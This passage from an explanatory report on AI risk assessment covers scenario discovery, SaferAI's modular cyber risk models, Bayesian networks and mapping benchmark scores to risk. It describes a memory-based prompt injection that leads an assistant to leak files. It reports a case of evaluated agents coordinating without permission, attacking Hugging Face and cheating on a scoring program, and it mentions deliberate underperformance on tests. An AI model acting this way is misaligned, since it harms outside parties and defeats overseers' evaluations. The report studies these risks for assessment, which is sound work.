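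### Adding persistent memory

Suppose a new technology lets an AI office assistant keep notes between conversations. The framework has no aspect named "persistent memory", but several existing aspects cover it, including the system's management of its own data, its knowledge of past episodes and the controls on who can access it.

Suppose the assessors vary only how well the assistant manages its own data. An assistant with an excellent memory might mention one client's confidential plans while advising a competitor, and one with a poor memory might store a false statement as fact and repeat it for months. The assessors find a more serious possibility when they consider memory and email access together. An outsider sends the company a document containing a hidden instruction, the assistant saves the instruction in its notes, and weeks later it forwards sensitive files to the outsider. Wisakanto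 and colleagues describe a closely related attack, in which a planted document corrupts the collection of files that a system consults for its answers.

By working backwards from the leaked files, the assessors might also find a route that involves no attacker. For example, if several colleagues use an assistant with one shared memory, it could tell one of them what another had said in confidence.

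To grade the email attack, suppose there is a 90% chance that the weakness exists, a 5% chance that someone exploits it against a given company within a year, and a 10% chance that this leads to a loss of $10 million. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.45%, or about one in 220. A loss of $10 million just reaches the lowest severity band, and the risk level is 3.

That is the risk to only one company. If 1,000 companies use the assistant and the attacks on them are independent, at least one such loss is almost certain within the year. Expected losses are $45 million, and the risk level is 4. If a single planted document could reach all 1,000 companies at once, the chance might stay near one in 220, but the loss would be $10 billion, which is in the "severe" band and would make the risk level 5. Testing a single copy of the assistant would not reveal this difference. In more detailed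 assessments, assessors therefore also go through a list of ways harm can spread or grow, including correlation between many copies of the same system.

### What the index can't supply

The assessors could fit memory into the existing aspects without redesigning anything. Analysts who work from a fixed set of attacks, such as the nine scenarios SaferAI selected, would have had to think of the new attack first. Jackson and colleagues describe the aspect-based approach favourably for similar reasons, though Wisakanto co-wrote their paper.

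No team can work through every combination. About 60 aspects make nearly 1,800 pairs and over 34,000 sets of three, even before the assessors choose a target or distinguish competence from incompetence. For ordinary assessments, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working with the ten broad groups, which make only 45 pairs. For combinations of three or more aspects, they suggest cataloguing threats that people already know or can think up, which is the kind of list the method was meant to improve on.

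Assessors still need imagination to notice a dangerous combination. An assessor who reaches "access control" knows where to look but has to think of what could go wrong there. *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, a page on the project's website, says that the framework may not capture unforeseen risks and that its ready-made categories and examples might limit what assessors consider. It also says that thorough assessments take a lot of time and expertise.

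There is also little evidence yet of how well the method works in practice. In 2025 its workbook was an early version in initial user testing. Expert reviewers liked how it breaks complex scenarios into parts, but Wisakanto and colleagues left it to future studies to examine how well assessors cover the possible hazards and how consistent their assessments are.

Comparing two teams' lists could give a rough estimate of how many scenarios both teams missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples, and the same arithmetic can work for scenarios. Suppose one team lists 50 scenarios, another lists 40, and 25 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all possible scenarios, the total is about 80, and the two teams together have missed 15. The true total is probably higher, because teams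 that use the same workbook and read the same literature will tend to miss the same scenarios.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test of completeness

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of AI agents. The agents were meant to work in isolation from one another, but they used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a days-long attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents on the board, some 700 of which took part in the attack. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

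The count comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three investigators worked at OpenAI over a total of six days. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary of the same title that the agents developed a way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, but *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it still hadn't disclosed some things.

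A general entry such as "loss of control" would cover this attack, but it is too vague for anyone to estimate a likelihood from it. A usable scenario would have to describe agents that, while still under evaluation, work together without permission and attack an outside company because doing so helps them with the test.

Scenario lists written for misuse start from human attackers, so they leave out AI systems that attack on their own. Jackson and colleagues find the same gap in the established frameworks for cyber risk.

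Wisakanto and colleagues came much closer in 2025. They list failures that arise only when several AI systems interact, including "harmful coordination". They also mention that systems may get around safety measures, or satisfy their objectives in ways their designers didn't anticipate. These cover most of the path, but none of the scenarios worked out in their paper combines them, and they name failures across multiple AI systems as a crucial gap in current methods. The literature on AI risk is large, so someone may well have published the full path elsewhere.

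Wisakanto and colleagues use the term "unknown knowns" for risks that people understand in principle but have overlooked. The Hugging Face attack seems closer to this than to a danger nobody could have conceived of. It still surprised people who study such systems professionally. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, calls it "an absolutely wild incident". An assessor filling in a workbook under a deadline might easily have missed it too.

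Assessors could have excluded the path at the start of an assessment, while writing down their assumptions about the system. One sample assumption in the framework is that the "system has no direct internet access". An assessor who treats this as a fact will probably dismiss any scenario in which the system attacks an outside company. A simple remedy is to include, for every such assumption, a scenario in which it is false. Even a small chance of failure matters when a developer runs many tests. If isolation failed in one evaluation out of 500, and a developer ran 500 evaluations a year, the chance of at least one failure that year would be about 63%.

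The three-part formula would also need to change. Its middle term is the chance that somebody misuses a capability, but in this case the agents acted without a human attacker. An assessor would have to replace that term with the chance that agents attack an outside target when they can, and then account for the number of evaluations that give them the opportunity.

The severity scale could also hide the problem. Its lowest band starts at one death or $10 million in damage, so an intrusion that did less harm would fall below the scale. Yet the same path could lead to a hospital or a power company next time, and an assessor who grades only the damage already done would miss that risk.

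Now that the attack has happened, assessors can add the scenario to their lists, but they still can't say how likely it is. One publicised attack doesn't reveal how often agents attempt something similar. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators need to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training. Without those counts, one assessor could put the yearly chance of a repeat at one in five and another at one in 500, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

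## Building the estimate from replaceable parts

Every scenario on the list needs a numerical estimate, and with AI that estimate won't stay accurate for long. Analysts can make it easier to revise by building it from separate parts, an approach engineers call modularity. Each part estimates one quantity, such as the number of attackers or how often an attack succeeds. When new evidence changes one of these values, analysts replace that part and keep the rest.

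Take an invented example. Fifty criminal groups each attempt a certain kind of extortion four times a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million:

50 × 4 × 5% × $2 million = $20 million a year

AI agents then take over much of the groups' routine work. Each group now makes 20 attempts a year, and 8% succeed:

50 × 20 × 8% × $2 million = $160 million a year

The analyst changed two numbers and kept the other two. The parts also show where the increase came from. With the new number of attempts alone, losses would have been $100 million, and with the new success rate alone, $32 million. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, to divide an increase among its causes. Here, attempts rose fivefold and total losses rose eightfold, so attempts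 account for ln 5 ÷ ln 8, or about 77% of the increase, and the success rate accounts for the other 23%. Halving any of the four numbers would halve the losses, so the part that grew most isn't necessarily the best one to reduce.

### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

SaferAI's cyber models, published in December 2025, follow this pattern. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe an attack by its actor, target and method, which they call the "vector". They rank actors on the think tank RAND's scale, which runs from OC1 (hobbyist hackers) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states). Targets come from government lists of critical infrastructure, and methods come from Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. These categories produce 560 combinations.

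The SaferAI team worked with four cybersecurity experts to narrow the combinations to nine scenarios. They favoured attacks with a long history and removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They also dropped attacks in which they expected AI to make little difference, and scenarios that closely resembled one another.

| Attacker level | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
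| OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Phishing and fraudulent business emails |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Buying stolen passwords, then stealing data for extortion |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Phishing that installs password-stealing software |
| OC3 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
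| OC3 | Small companies | Ransomware combined with data theft |
| OC3 | Large companies | Ransomware combined with data theft |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure facilities | Sabotage of industrial control systems |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure facilities | Sabotage of industrial control systems |
| OC5 | Government and defence targets | Espionage with malware that keeps changing its form |

Two pairs of scenarios differ only in the size of the target. The team included them to find out whether AI helps attackers move up to larger and better-defended victims.

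This selection can go out of date as easily as any number in the models. The team left out hobbyists who attack power stations because hobbyists generally can't do it, but AI could change that, and an analyst who only updates the nine scenarios would miss the change. It would be sensible to keep a list of the discarded combinations, with the reason for discarding each, and to check those reasons whenever a more capable kind of AI appears. A new AI system could invalidate "no hobbyist has the skill" within months, while "this duplicates another scenario" will probably stay true for years.

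### Dividing an attack into steps

An attack succeeds only if every step in a series succeeds, so SaferAI breaks the success rate down further. The steps come from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK has 14 "tactics", which are goals such as getting into a network, moving between its computers or taking data out. Under each tactic it lists "techniques", which are specific ways of reaching that goal.

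Suppose the 5% success rate in the extortion example comes from three steps. The groups get into the victim's network half the time. Once inside, they manage to spread to other computers 40% of the time, and once they have spread, they steal enough data to extort a payment 25% of the time:

50% × 40% × 25% = 5%

If AI raises only the middle step's number, from 40% to 64%, the overall success rate becomes 8%, and the analyst doesn't have to re-estimate the other two steps.

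Murray and colleagues decided against mapping every route through one typical network in detail because real networks vary, data on any particular set-up are sparse, and experts would have had to supply more estimates than they could feasibly give. ATT&CK tactics are coarser, which probably makes them last longer. For example, stealing a company's data requires getting into its network and taking the data out, whether a person or an AI agent does it.

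The SaferAI team includes a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. They often set the success rate of early tactics, such as researching the target, to 100%, because a group that fails at this stage never launches the attack. Such failures reduce the number of attempts instead, and the quality of the research affects the success rates of later steps. This avoids counting the same failure twice, but it also means that some improvements in AI have no separate part in the estimate. If a new system is excellent at researching victims, the analyst has to work out which later steps this makes easier and raise their success rates.

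A tactic can also be split into its techniques. The team do so only under certain conditions:

- AI helps with the techniques to different degrees, so they need separate measurements.
- The techniques are essential to the scenario, since ATT&CK contains many that matter only in special situations.
- Enough is known about how the attackers work. State hackers' methods are often secret or highly varied, so the team estimate their chance of getting in as a whole.
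- The step is a real obstacle. If a step already succeeds 95% of the time, even perfect AI could raise the total by only about 5%, so dividing it up adds work and hardly changes the result.

After splitting a tactic, the team chooses a rule for recombining the techniques. Suppose phishing has a 30% chance of success and exploiting a software flaw has a 20% chance. If the attack needs both, the chance is 30% × 20%, or 6%. If either is enough and the group can try both independently, it is 30% + 20% − 6%, or 44%. If trying one rules out the other, the group has to choose, so its chance is at most 30%. Murray and colleagues give the example of smuggling data out through a hidden network channel or on an insider's USB stick, where using one method could expose the other.

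These rules make it easy to add a new method. Suppose AI-generated phone calls give the group another way in, with a 25% chance of success. If the group can try all three methods, its chance of getting in rises from 44% to 58%, and the estimates for later steps stay the same. If it can try only one, its chance stays the same, because phishing is still the best choice.

An analyst can also allow for methods nobody has thought of by adding a "leak" term, a small chance that the step succeeds in some way the model doesn't include. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row does the same for a whole table of scenarios. A leak of 5% would raise the original 44% to about 47%. SaferAI set this term to zero for simplicity, so its models assume that attackers have no routes beyond those the analysts or their experts considered.

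Sometimes an analyst needs to remove a part. Murray and colleagues mention Cl0p, a ransomware group that was known for both encrypting and stealing victims' files but now increasingly only steals them. For such attacks, an analyst can delete the encryption step. If that step used to succeed 80% of the time, deleting it raises the attack's estimated success rate by a quarter. The analyst also needs to re-estimate the harm per successful attack, because victims lose less business when their computers still work.

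### What a replacement has to match

A new number can replace an old one in a model only if both measure the same thing. In one SaferAI scenario, criminals run phishing campaigns of hundreds or thousands of emails each, so an "attempt" could mean a campaign or a single email. Suppose it means a campaign in the extortion example, and a security company then reports that each group sends 20,000 emails a year. An analyst who enters 20,000 as the number of attempts and keeps the 5% success rate will get annual losses of $100 billion. Few people would believe that result, but a mismatch that made the answer only three times too high could easily go unnoticed.

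Each step's probability also depends on the attacker having passed the earlier steps. The 40% in the example is the chance of spreading through a network for groups that have already got in, and those groups tend to be more skilled than average. Suppose half of all groups are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 80% of the time, while the other half succeed 20% of the time. Overall, 34% of attacks pass both steps, because the skilled groups usually pass both and the others usually fail at the first. Multiplying the average success rate for each step, 50%, would give only 25%. Among groups that pass the first step, the chance of passing the second is 68%. If an analyst replaces that 68% with a figure for all groups, the estimate will be too low even though the new figure is accurate.

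Bayesian networks are designed for connections like these. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. An analyst can add "attacker's skill" as a shared cause, with arrows to every step it affects. In SaferAI's networks, the shared causes are scores on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. When a new AI system gets a higher score, the estimates for all the steps linked to that score change together, so the analyst doesn't have to remember to update each one.

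The same care is necessary when two routes to a harm share a step. Suppose attackers get into a network half the time, and from there can try two independent ways of stealing the data, each of which works 40% of the time. Each full route therefore succeeds 20% of the time. Treating the routes as independent gives a 36% chance of theft, but the correct answer is 32%, because an attacker who fails to get in fails on both routes. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate shared steps separately.

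Separate scenarios can also share parts. Some criminals break into networks and sell the access to ransomware gangs. SaferAI modelled these sellers in detail but estimated the later ransomware attacks more roughly, and Murray and colleagues suggest linking the two models in future. A better estimate of how much access is for sale would then automatically update the ransomware estimate. But errors in a shared part also spread. If testers fail to bring out everything an AI system can do, or the system deliberately underperforms, every estimate that relies on the test will be too low. Using nine scenarios doesn't protect against such an error, because it shifts all of them in the same direction.

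SaferAI's models leave out some connections, such as the one between an attack's success rate and the number of actors. More groups would probably try an attack once it starts to succeed more often. In the extortion example, if the higher success rate attracted another 25 groups, losses would be $240 million instead of $160 million.

They also assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could multiply by the chance that an attacker gets past the system's safeguards. Multiplying the whole estimate by that chance would leave out losses from groups that fail to get past the safeguards but still attack in the old way. If only 40% of the groups get past the safeguards, they cause $64 million in losses (40% of $160 million). The other 30 groups cause $12 million, which brings the total to $76 million.

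### Attacks without an attacker

The "number of actors" doesn't cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which no person chose to make, but the rest of the model may still be usable. An analyst could replace actors and attempts with the number of times people run such agents and the chance that a run turns into an attack. With invented figures of 100 million runs a year, a one-in-a-million chance per run, an 8% success rate and $2 million per success, the expected loss is $16 million a year. The success rate and the cost per success come from the old model, but the analyst would have to check that both still apply. An agent that attacks a company to cheat on a test isn't looking for a ransom, so the cost per success could differ.

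The chance per run is very hard to estimate, and there is no baseline to start from. Murray and colleagues describe a similar problem for attacks that people have never carried out, such as amateur hackers breaking into the industrial controls of a uranium processing plant. The baseline has zero actors and zero attempts, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero, so someone has to estimate the new number from scratch. Murray and colleagues say that wholly novel attacks would need a different approach to risk modelling.

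### A network with defenders in it

SaferAI's models treat defences as fixed. Murray and colleagues explain that attackers will probably adopt AI sooner than defenders, which is a fair reason for leaving defenders out of a first version. But such models can't show defenders bringing the risk back down after AI has raised it. In a January 2026 paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a Bayesian network in which defences have their own variables.

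SaferAI estimates losses in dollars, while Jackson and colleagues use the Berkeley network to estimate how likely it is that AI has crossed a risk threshold. Their sample threshold is crossed when AI changes attackers' methods so much that attackers outpace defenders, or when the change amounts to "a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape". They judge whether attackers have outpaced defenders by how easily defenders can block the new methods and recover from incidents. They divide the threshold into areas such as finding software flaws, stealing passwords and deceiving people, and work through phishing in detail.

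Jackson and colleagues' variables for phishing include how credible the messages are, how well AI writes, who the attackers are, what share of messages the defences detect and how fast defenders adapt. The evidence for these variables comes from many kinds of sources, including an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which 54% of people clicked on links in phishing messages from an automated AI system. About as many clicked on links in messages by human experts, but only 12% did so for ordinary phishing messages. Heiding and colleagues also found that an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could detect 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

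Each result is misleading without the other. The click rates alone suggest that AI makes phishing 4.5 times as effective. But if every inbox had a filter that caught 97.25% of the messages, only about 1.5% of AI-written attempts would reach someone and get a click, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing with no filter. This calculation is crude, because many organisations won't have such a filter and attackers will learn to get past it, but it shows that how well AI-written phishing works depends at least as much on the defences as on the AI system's writing.

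An invented network with two of the Berkeley variables shows how the method combines such evidence. The analyst first fills in a table with the chance that phishing has outpaced defence in each situation:

| Phishing messages | Defenders adapt | Chance that phishing has outpaced defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Quickly | 1% |
| Ordinary | Slowly | 10% |
| Convincing | Quickly | 20% |
| Convincing | Slowly | 80% |

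Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that attackers can produce convincing messages in bulk, and a 60% chance that defenders adapt quickly. Weighting each row by its probability gives:

(0.5 × 0.6 × 1%) + (0.5 × 0.4 × 10%) + (0.5 × 0.6 × 20%) + (0.5 × 0.4 × 80%) ≈ 24%

A new AI system then raises the chance of convincing messages to 90%. The analyst changes that one number, and the chance that AI has crossed the threshold rises to 40%. Later, companies install much better filters, and the chance that defenders adapt quickly rises from 60% to 90%. The estimate drops back to 24%, although the AI system is as capable as before.

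The analyst can also use the network to work backwards from an outcome to its likely causes. Suppose the estimate is still the original 24% when incident data show that phishing has outpaced defence. The chance that defenders are slow to adapt then rises from 40% to 74%. SaferAI's networks can't do this for the steps of an attack because the team gave them only enough detail to calculate the overall chance of success, which kept the number of estimates manageable.

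But the Berkeley approach doesn't estimate losses, so a regulator couldn't compare its result with a limit of $50 million a year. And the 24% means little until somebody defines "outpaced" precisely. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their sample threshold keeps some of the weaknesses they criticise in companies' thresholds. They also warn that analysts must regularly review a network's structure as well as its numbers, which takes dedicated research.

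### Feedback and growing tables

A standard Bayesian network can't represent the feedback between attackers and defenders because its arrows can't form a loop. For example, successful phishing leads companies to buy better filters, the filters make phishing less successful, and the attackers respond by changing their messages or targets. An analyst can draw an arrow from filters to phishing success or from phishing success to filters, but not both.

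One way around this is to make a copy of the network for each quarter of the year, with arrows that run only forwards in time. Phishing losses in spring then affect the filters in summer, which affect the losses in autumn. The analyst then has to fill in four networks and estimate how quickly each side reacts. SaferAI chose a single network without time steps because it was estimating only one year and had little data. That choice is reasonable for a year with little change, but doubtful when both sides acquire new AI systems every few months.

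Another difficulty is that the tables grow exponentially with the number of causes. Two causes with two states each need four rows, as in the phishing example. Five causes with four states each need 1,024 rows, and ten need over a million. No expert can fill in a table that large, and incident records are far too sparse to fill it.

This growth limits how easily the parts can be replaced. Changing the probability of an existing cause, such as convincing messages, takes one new number. But adding a cause with four states, such as the use of cloned voices, makes the table four times as long, and the old rows may also need new values because the experts who filled them in hadn't considered cloned voices. SaferAI faced the same growth when it considered using several benchmarks for one risk factor. With five levels of difficulty per benchmark, one benchmark requires five estimates, two require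 25 and three require 125. The team settled for one benchmark per factor, even though a single benchmark often covers only some of the relevant skills.

Analysts can keep the tables small by grouping causes. Four causes with four states each need a table of 256 rows if they all point directly to the outcome. If two of them instead feed into "quality of the attack" and the other two into "quality of the defence", each with four states, three tables of 16 rows are enough. The grouping loses some detail, since it treats all attacks of the same quality alike. It also makes later changes easier, because analysts need to revise only the attack table when attackers learn a new trick.

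### Asking for the total directly

SaferAI's researchers have also had to answer a more basic objection, that they could simply ask experts for the total. One critic proposed giving cybersecurity experts everything known about a new AI system and asking how much damage it will do in a year. The critic thought their answer would probably be more accurate than multiplying narrow estimates together, because experts who think about the whole problem can allow for reactions that the formula omits. For example, many more criminals will try an attack if it becomes very profitable. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence, and attackers will run out of easy victims.

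The extortion example shows how much these reactions could matter. After the AI agents arrive, the formula gives $160 million in losses. If the profits double the number of groups and defenders do nothing, losses reach $320 million. If no new groups join and defenders cut the success rate to 2%, losses are only $40 million. These outcomes differ by a factor of eight, which is as large as AI's entire effect in the original calculation.

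The critic also thought that narrow questions could hide disagreement. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and the modellers have settled that question for them by choosing the formula.

SaferAI's researchers replied that the experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about. They also cited studies of expert judgement that favoured breaking a question down, but admitted that the studies were old and might not apply to this kind of modelling. They said that experts answering a broad question may each have a different scenario in mind, which makes it hard to tell a real disagreement from a misunderstanding. A single total, like any coarse estimate, also doesn't show defenders where AI has helped.

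Narrow questions can also be misunderstood. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues warn that experts who estimate narrow steps may each imagine a different way of carrying them out. Multiplying their answers could then produce an estimate for an attack that none of them had in mind. They add that asking about the overall outcome avoids this, because the experts are all estimating the same result.

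SaferAI's researchers conceded that treating attackers and defenders as static is probably the biggest drawback of their models for now, but they weren't convinced that experts could do better by accounting for the two sides' reactions in their heads. Nobody has settled this by comparing the two kinds of estimate with what later happened. The critic seems right that a formula with fixed defences can miss the total by a wide margin. But a direct estimate from experts is harder to keep up to date because it has no separate parts to replace. When the next AI system appears, the experts have to start again, and nobody can tell which of their earlier reasons still hold.

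The researchers want to use both methods and correct the detailed estimate with the direct one. Suppose the formula gives $160 million and the same experts, asked directly, say $60 million. The modellers can then ask what explains the gap. If most of the experts expect companies to improve their defences within months, the modellers need to add a part for that. If the experts instead doubt that criminals can find enough victims for 1,000 attempts a year, the modellers can lower that number and keep the structure.

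### Outside cybersecurity

SaferAI has tested its method in depth only on cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues believe it also suits biological and other weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, because all of these involve an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm. But the cyber models depend heavily on ATT&CK, a shared catalogue of attack steps, and none of the other fields appears to have one as widely shared. If one team divides a biological attack into five steps and another into eight, a new estimate of how much AI helps with one of the five may not fit into the other team's model.

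Manipulation is hard to divide into steps that either succeed or fail, since a campaign may slightly shift millions of people's opinions without clearly succeeding with anyone. Loss of control has no baseline without AI, and its "actor" is the AI system itself, so two of the four parts in the misuse formula need new definitions before anyone can estimate them. SaferAI's researchers say they are taking a very different, more qualitative approach for loss of control.

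## Linking test results to the estimate and replacing tests that saturate

A risk model built from replaceable parts still needs new numbers from experts whenever a more capable AI system appears. Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and cybersecurity. By then the developer may have released another system.

SaferAI avoids this by asking experts once, in advance, about AI systems that may not exist yet. The experts estimate each risk factor at several levels of AI ability, which the analysts define with tasks from a benchmark. Their answers form a fixed mapping from test scores to risk factors, so when a new system comes out, the analyst needs only its score to estimate them.

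### From a test score to a risk factor

Murray and colleagues examined two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. They wanted the best systems to still score well below the maximum, other researchers to accept the test as sound, and the tasks to resemble the steps of a real attack. They also wanted a fixed scoring method, because replacing an AI grader makes old and new scores impossible to compare. Most candidates failed because they used AI graders or multiple-choice questions.

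The two remaining tests were Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which a contestant breaks into a program or cracks a code to find a hidden piece of text. BountyBench uses real software flaws from schemes that pay outsiders to report them. It tests whether an AI system can detect, exploit or repair each flaw. SaferAI uses the detection scores because detection is the hardest of the three tasks.

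The analysts then rank each benchmark's tasks by difficulty. For Cybench, they use the time the fastest human team needed for each task. BountyBench has no such measure, so they have a language model rank its tasks in four ways, for example by repeatedly picking the easiest one left. They combine the four lists with a Borda count, which gives each task points for its place in every list and adds them up. A cybersecurity expert checks part of the combined ranking.

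Next, they pick about five tasks, from easy to hard, and ask the experts what value the risk factor would take if each task were the hardest an AI system could solve. Murray and colleagues count a task as solved if the system succeeds more than nine times out of ten. The experts assume that the system can also solve every easier task and will usually fail at harder ones. They are supposed to consider what else such a system could probably do, since attackers don't need to solve that particular task.

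Take the middle step of the extortion example, in which criminals who have got into a network try to spread to other computers. An invented mapping for this step might look like this:

| Hardest task solved, out of 40 | Chance of spreading |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 30 | 64% |
| 40 | 70% |

Suppose a new AI system can solve tasks up to number 25. The experts gave estimates for tasks 20 and 30 but not for 25, so the analyst interpolates. Halfway between 50% and 64% is a 57% chance of spreading. The other two steps still succeed 50% and 25% of the time, so the whole attack now succeeds about 7.1% of the time. With 50 groups each making 20 attempts a year, at $2 million per success, losses come to about $142 million a year. If the next system reaches task 30, the chance of spreading rises to 64% and annual losses to $160 million. The analyst can make both updates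 without consulting the experts again.

### Fitting real results to the mapping

The mapping requires a single "hardest task solved", but real AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues knew of in 2025 came from OpenAI's o3 model, which detected five flaws. In SaferAI's ranking of 47 tasks, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The analysts added the five ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting from number 1, whose ranks added up to no more than 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to solve those 14 tasks. It had failed 12 of them and solved three much harder ones. Murray and colleagues admit that the procedure is imperfect. For an attacker who needs only one serious flaw, those three successes could matter more than the 12 failures.

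Human solving times are also an unreliable measure of difficulty, since a puzzle can take people hours just because it is tedious. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, found that some AI systems solved a larger share of Cybench's hard puzzles than of its medium ones.

Some risk factors also have little to do with either benchmark. SaferAI linked ransom negotiation to Cybench, reasoning that performance on its code-breaking tasks gives some indication of how well an attacker can encrypt files, which might affect the negotiation. Murray and colleagues concede that the size of the ransom may be unrelated to performance on either test.

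Experts in SaferAI's workshop gave a reason this weakness is becoming more serious. When AI systems acquired most of their skills from broad initial training, those skills improved together, so a system that was good at programming was probably also good at negotiating. Reinforcement learning can make a system much better at mathematics and programming while hardly improving its writing. If they are right, a change in training methods can make part of the mapping wrong even though the test still measures hacking ability well.

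### When every system gets full marks

In the invented mapping, a system that solves all 40 tasks gives attackers a 70% chance of spreading, which means $175 million in expected losses. Suppose two systems both solve all 40, but attackers spread 70% of the time with the weaker one and 95% of the time with the stronger one. The true expected losses for the stronger system are about $238 million, yet the estimate is $175 million for both. The test has saturated, so the estimate will stay the same for every later system, however capable.

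An analyst should report the figure as a minimum, "at least $175 million", only if the systems' abilities exceed what the test can measure. Systems can also reach full marks because their training data included the tasks or their solutions. Their scores then exaggerate their ability, and true losses could be lower than the estimate. The analyst therefore has to know why the scores are high before deciding whether the estimate is too low or too high.

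A test can saturate below 100%. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, argues that this has happened to CyberGym, a benchmark in which AI systems reproduce known software flaws. If four of a test's 40 tasks are faulty and nobody can solve them, the highest possible score is 36, and an analyst who waits for 40 will never conclude that the test has saturated. SaferAI's mapping also has a ceiling below full marks. The hardest Cybench task that the experts considered is number 38 of the 42 in the online version, so a system gets no credit for solving the last four.

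Cybench saturated quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of its tasks in May 2024. In late 2025, Murray and colleagues put the state of the art at about 48%, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the card's cyber chapter, the model solved, on the first attempt, all 35 tasks that Anthropic could run. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 did too. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about the most advanced systems. In SaferAI's five-level mapping for human experts, the best score rose from the second level to the fifth in about half a year.

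BountyBench results are much scarcer. The 12.5% score that SaferAI used came from o3, and Murray and colleagues noted at the time that the public leaderboard lacked newer models, so they were probably underestimating the state of the art. Systems released in 2026 very likely score far higher. SaferAI's December 2025 risk models still rely on these two benchmarks, and it is unclear whether SaferAI has chosen replacements.

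The risk estimate may suffer less when AI saturates Cybench than when it saturates BountyBench. Human experts raised their estimates more steeply from one BountyBench task to the next than they did for Cybench. SaferAI links Cybench to the spreading step, where a language model used in place of the experts put the most likely success rate at about 70% with the best AI of late 2025 and 71% with AI that solves the whole test. If that is right, attackers' success at this step depends mostly on how the victim has set up the network, and a better test would hardly change the estimate. BountyBench is used to estimate the number of attackers, among other things, and the language model raised that number from 12 groups to 18 for the same improvement in AI. An analyst with a limited budget should therefore first replace the tests whose linked risk factors were still rising steeply near the top score.

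### One system, several scores

*CT0* (2026), a paper on a small cybersecurity model, describes two ways of running Cybench that produce very different scores. In one, a system gets three attempts at each whole puzzle, with up to 300 actions and $40 of computation per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 27 of 33 puzzles this way, and alias3, from the same developers as CT0, solved 28. In the other, testers split the puzzles into 171 guided subtasks and allow one attempt at each, on a small budget. The best system tested this way solved 56.1% of the subtasks.

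*CT0* warns that the two kinds of score aren't comparable. An analyst who entered 56.1% into SaferAI's mapping anyway would get the second of the five levels, although the most advanced systems now reach the fifth. The subtasks leave room for improvement and can register progress in small models, but SaferAI's experts gave their answers for whole puzzles, so using subtasks would mean asking them again.

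Scores also depend on how much computation the testers pay for. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, finds that on hard cyber tasks even modest improvements take exponentially more computation. In its tests, attempts limited to 50 million tokens each cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. That is cheap for a criminal with one valuable target, but a tester who runs 100 tasks with ten attempts each pays about $10,000 for every AI system and may stop sooner than an attacker would.

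Cheating is harder to deal with. METR measures a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system can complete half the time. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 succeed honestly, 30 succeed by cheating and 30 fail. The success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester discards the attempts that involved cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Even moderate differences like these in the success rate can produce huge differences in the time horizon, because the time horizon is the task length at which the success rate drops to 50%.

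None of these treatments suits every purpose. A system that passes a programming test by tampering with the scoring program hasn't shown that it can program, but it has found and exploited a software flaw, which an analyst of cyberattacks would want to know.

A test can look saturated with one harness and far from saturated with another. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well AI systems work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. It scored 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

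An entry in the mapping therefore has to specify the whole set-up, as a capability limit does, including how cheating is scored. For a misuse estimate, it makes sense to use the best set-up that the attackers in the scenario could plausibly build or buy. That will differ between a hobbyist and a state, so one AI model may need two scores in the same risk model.

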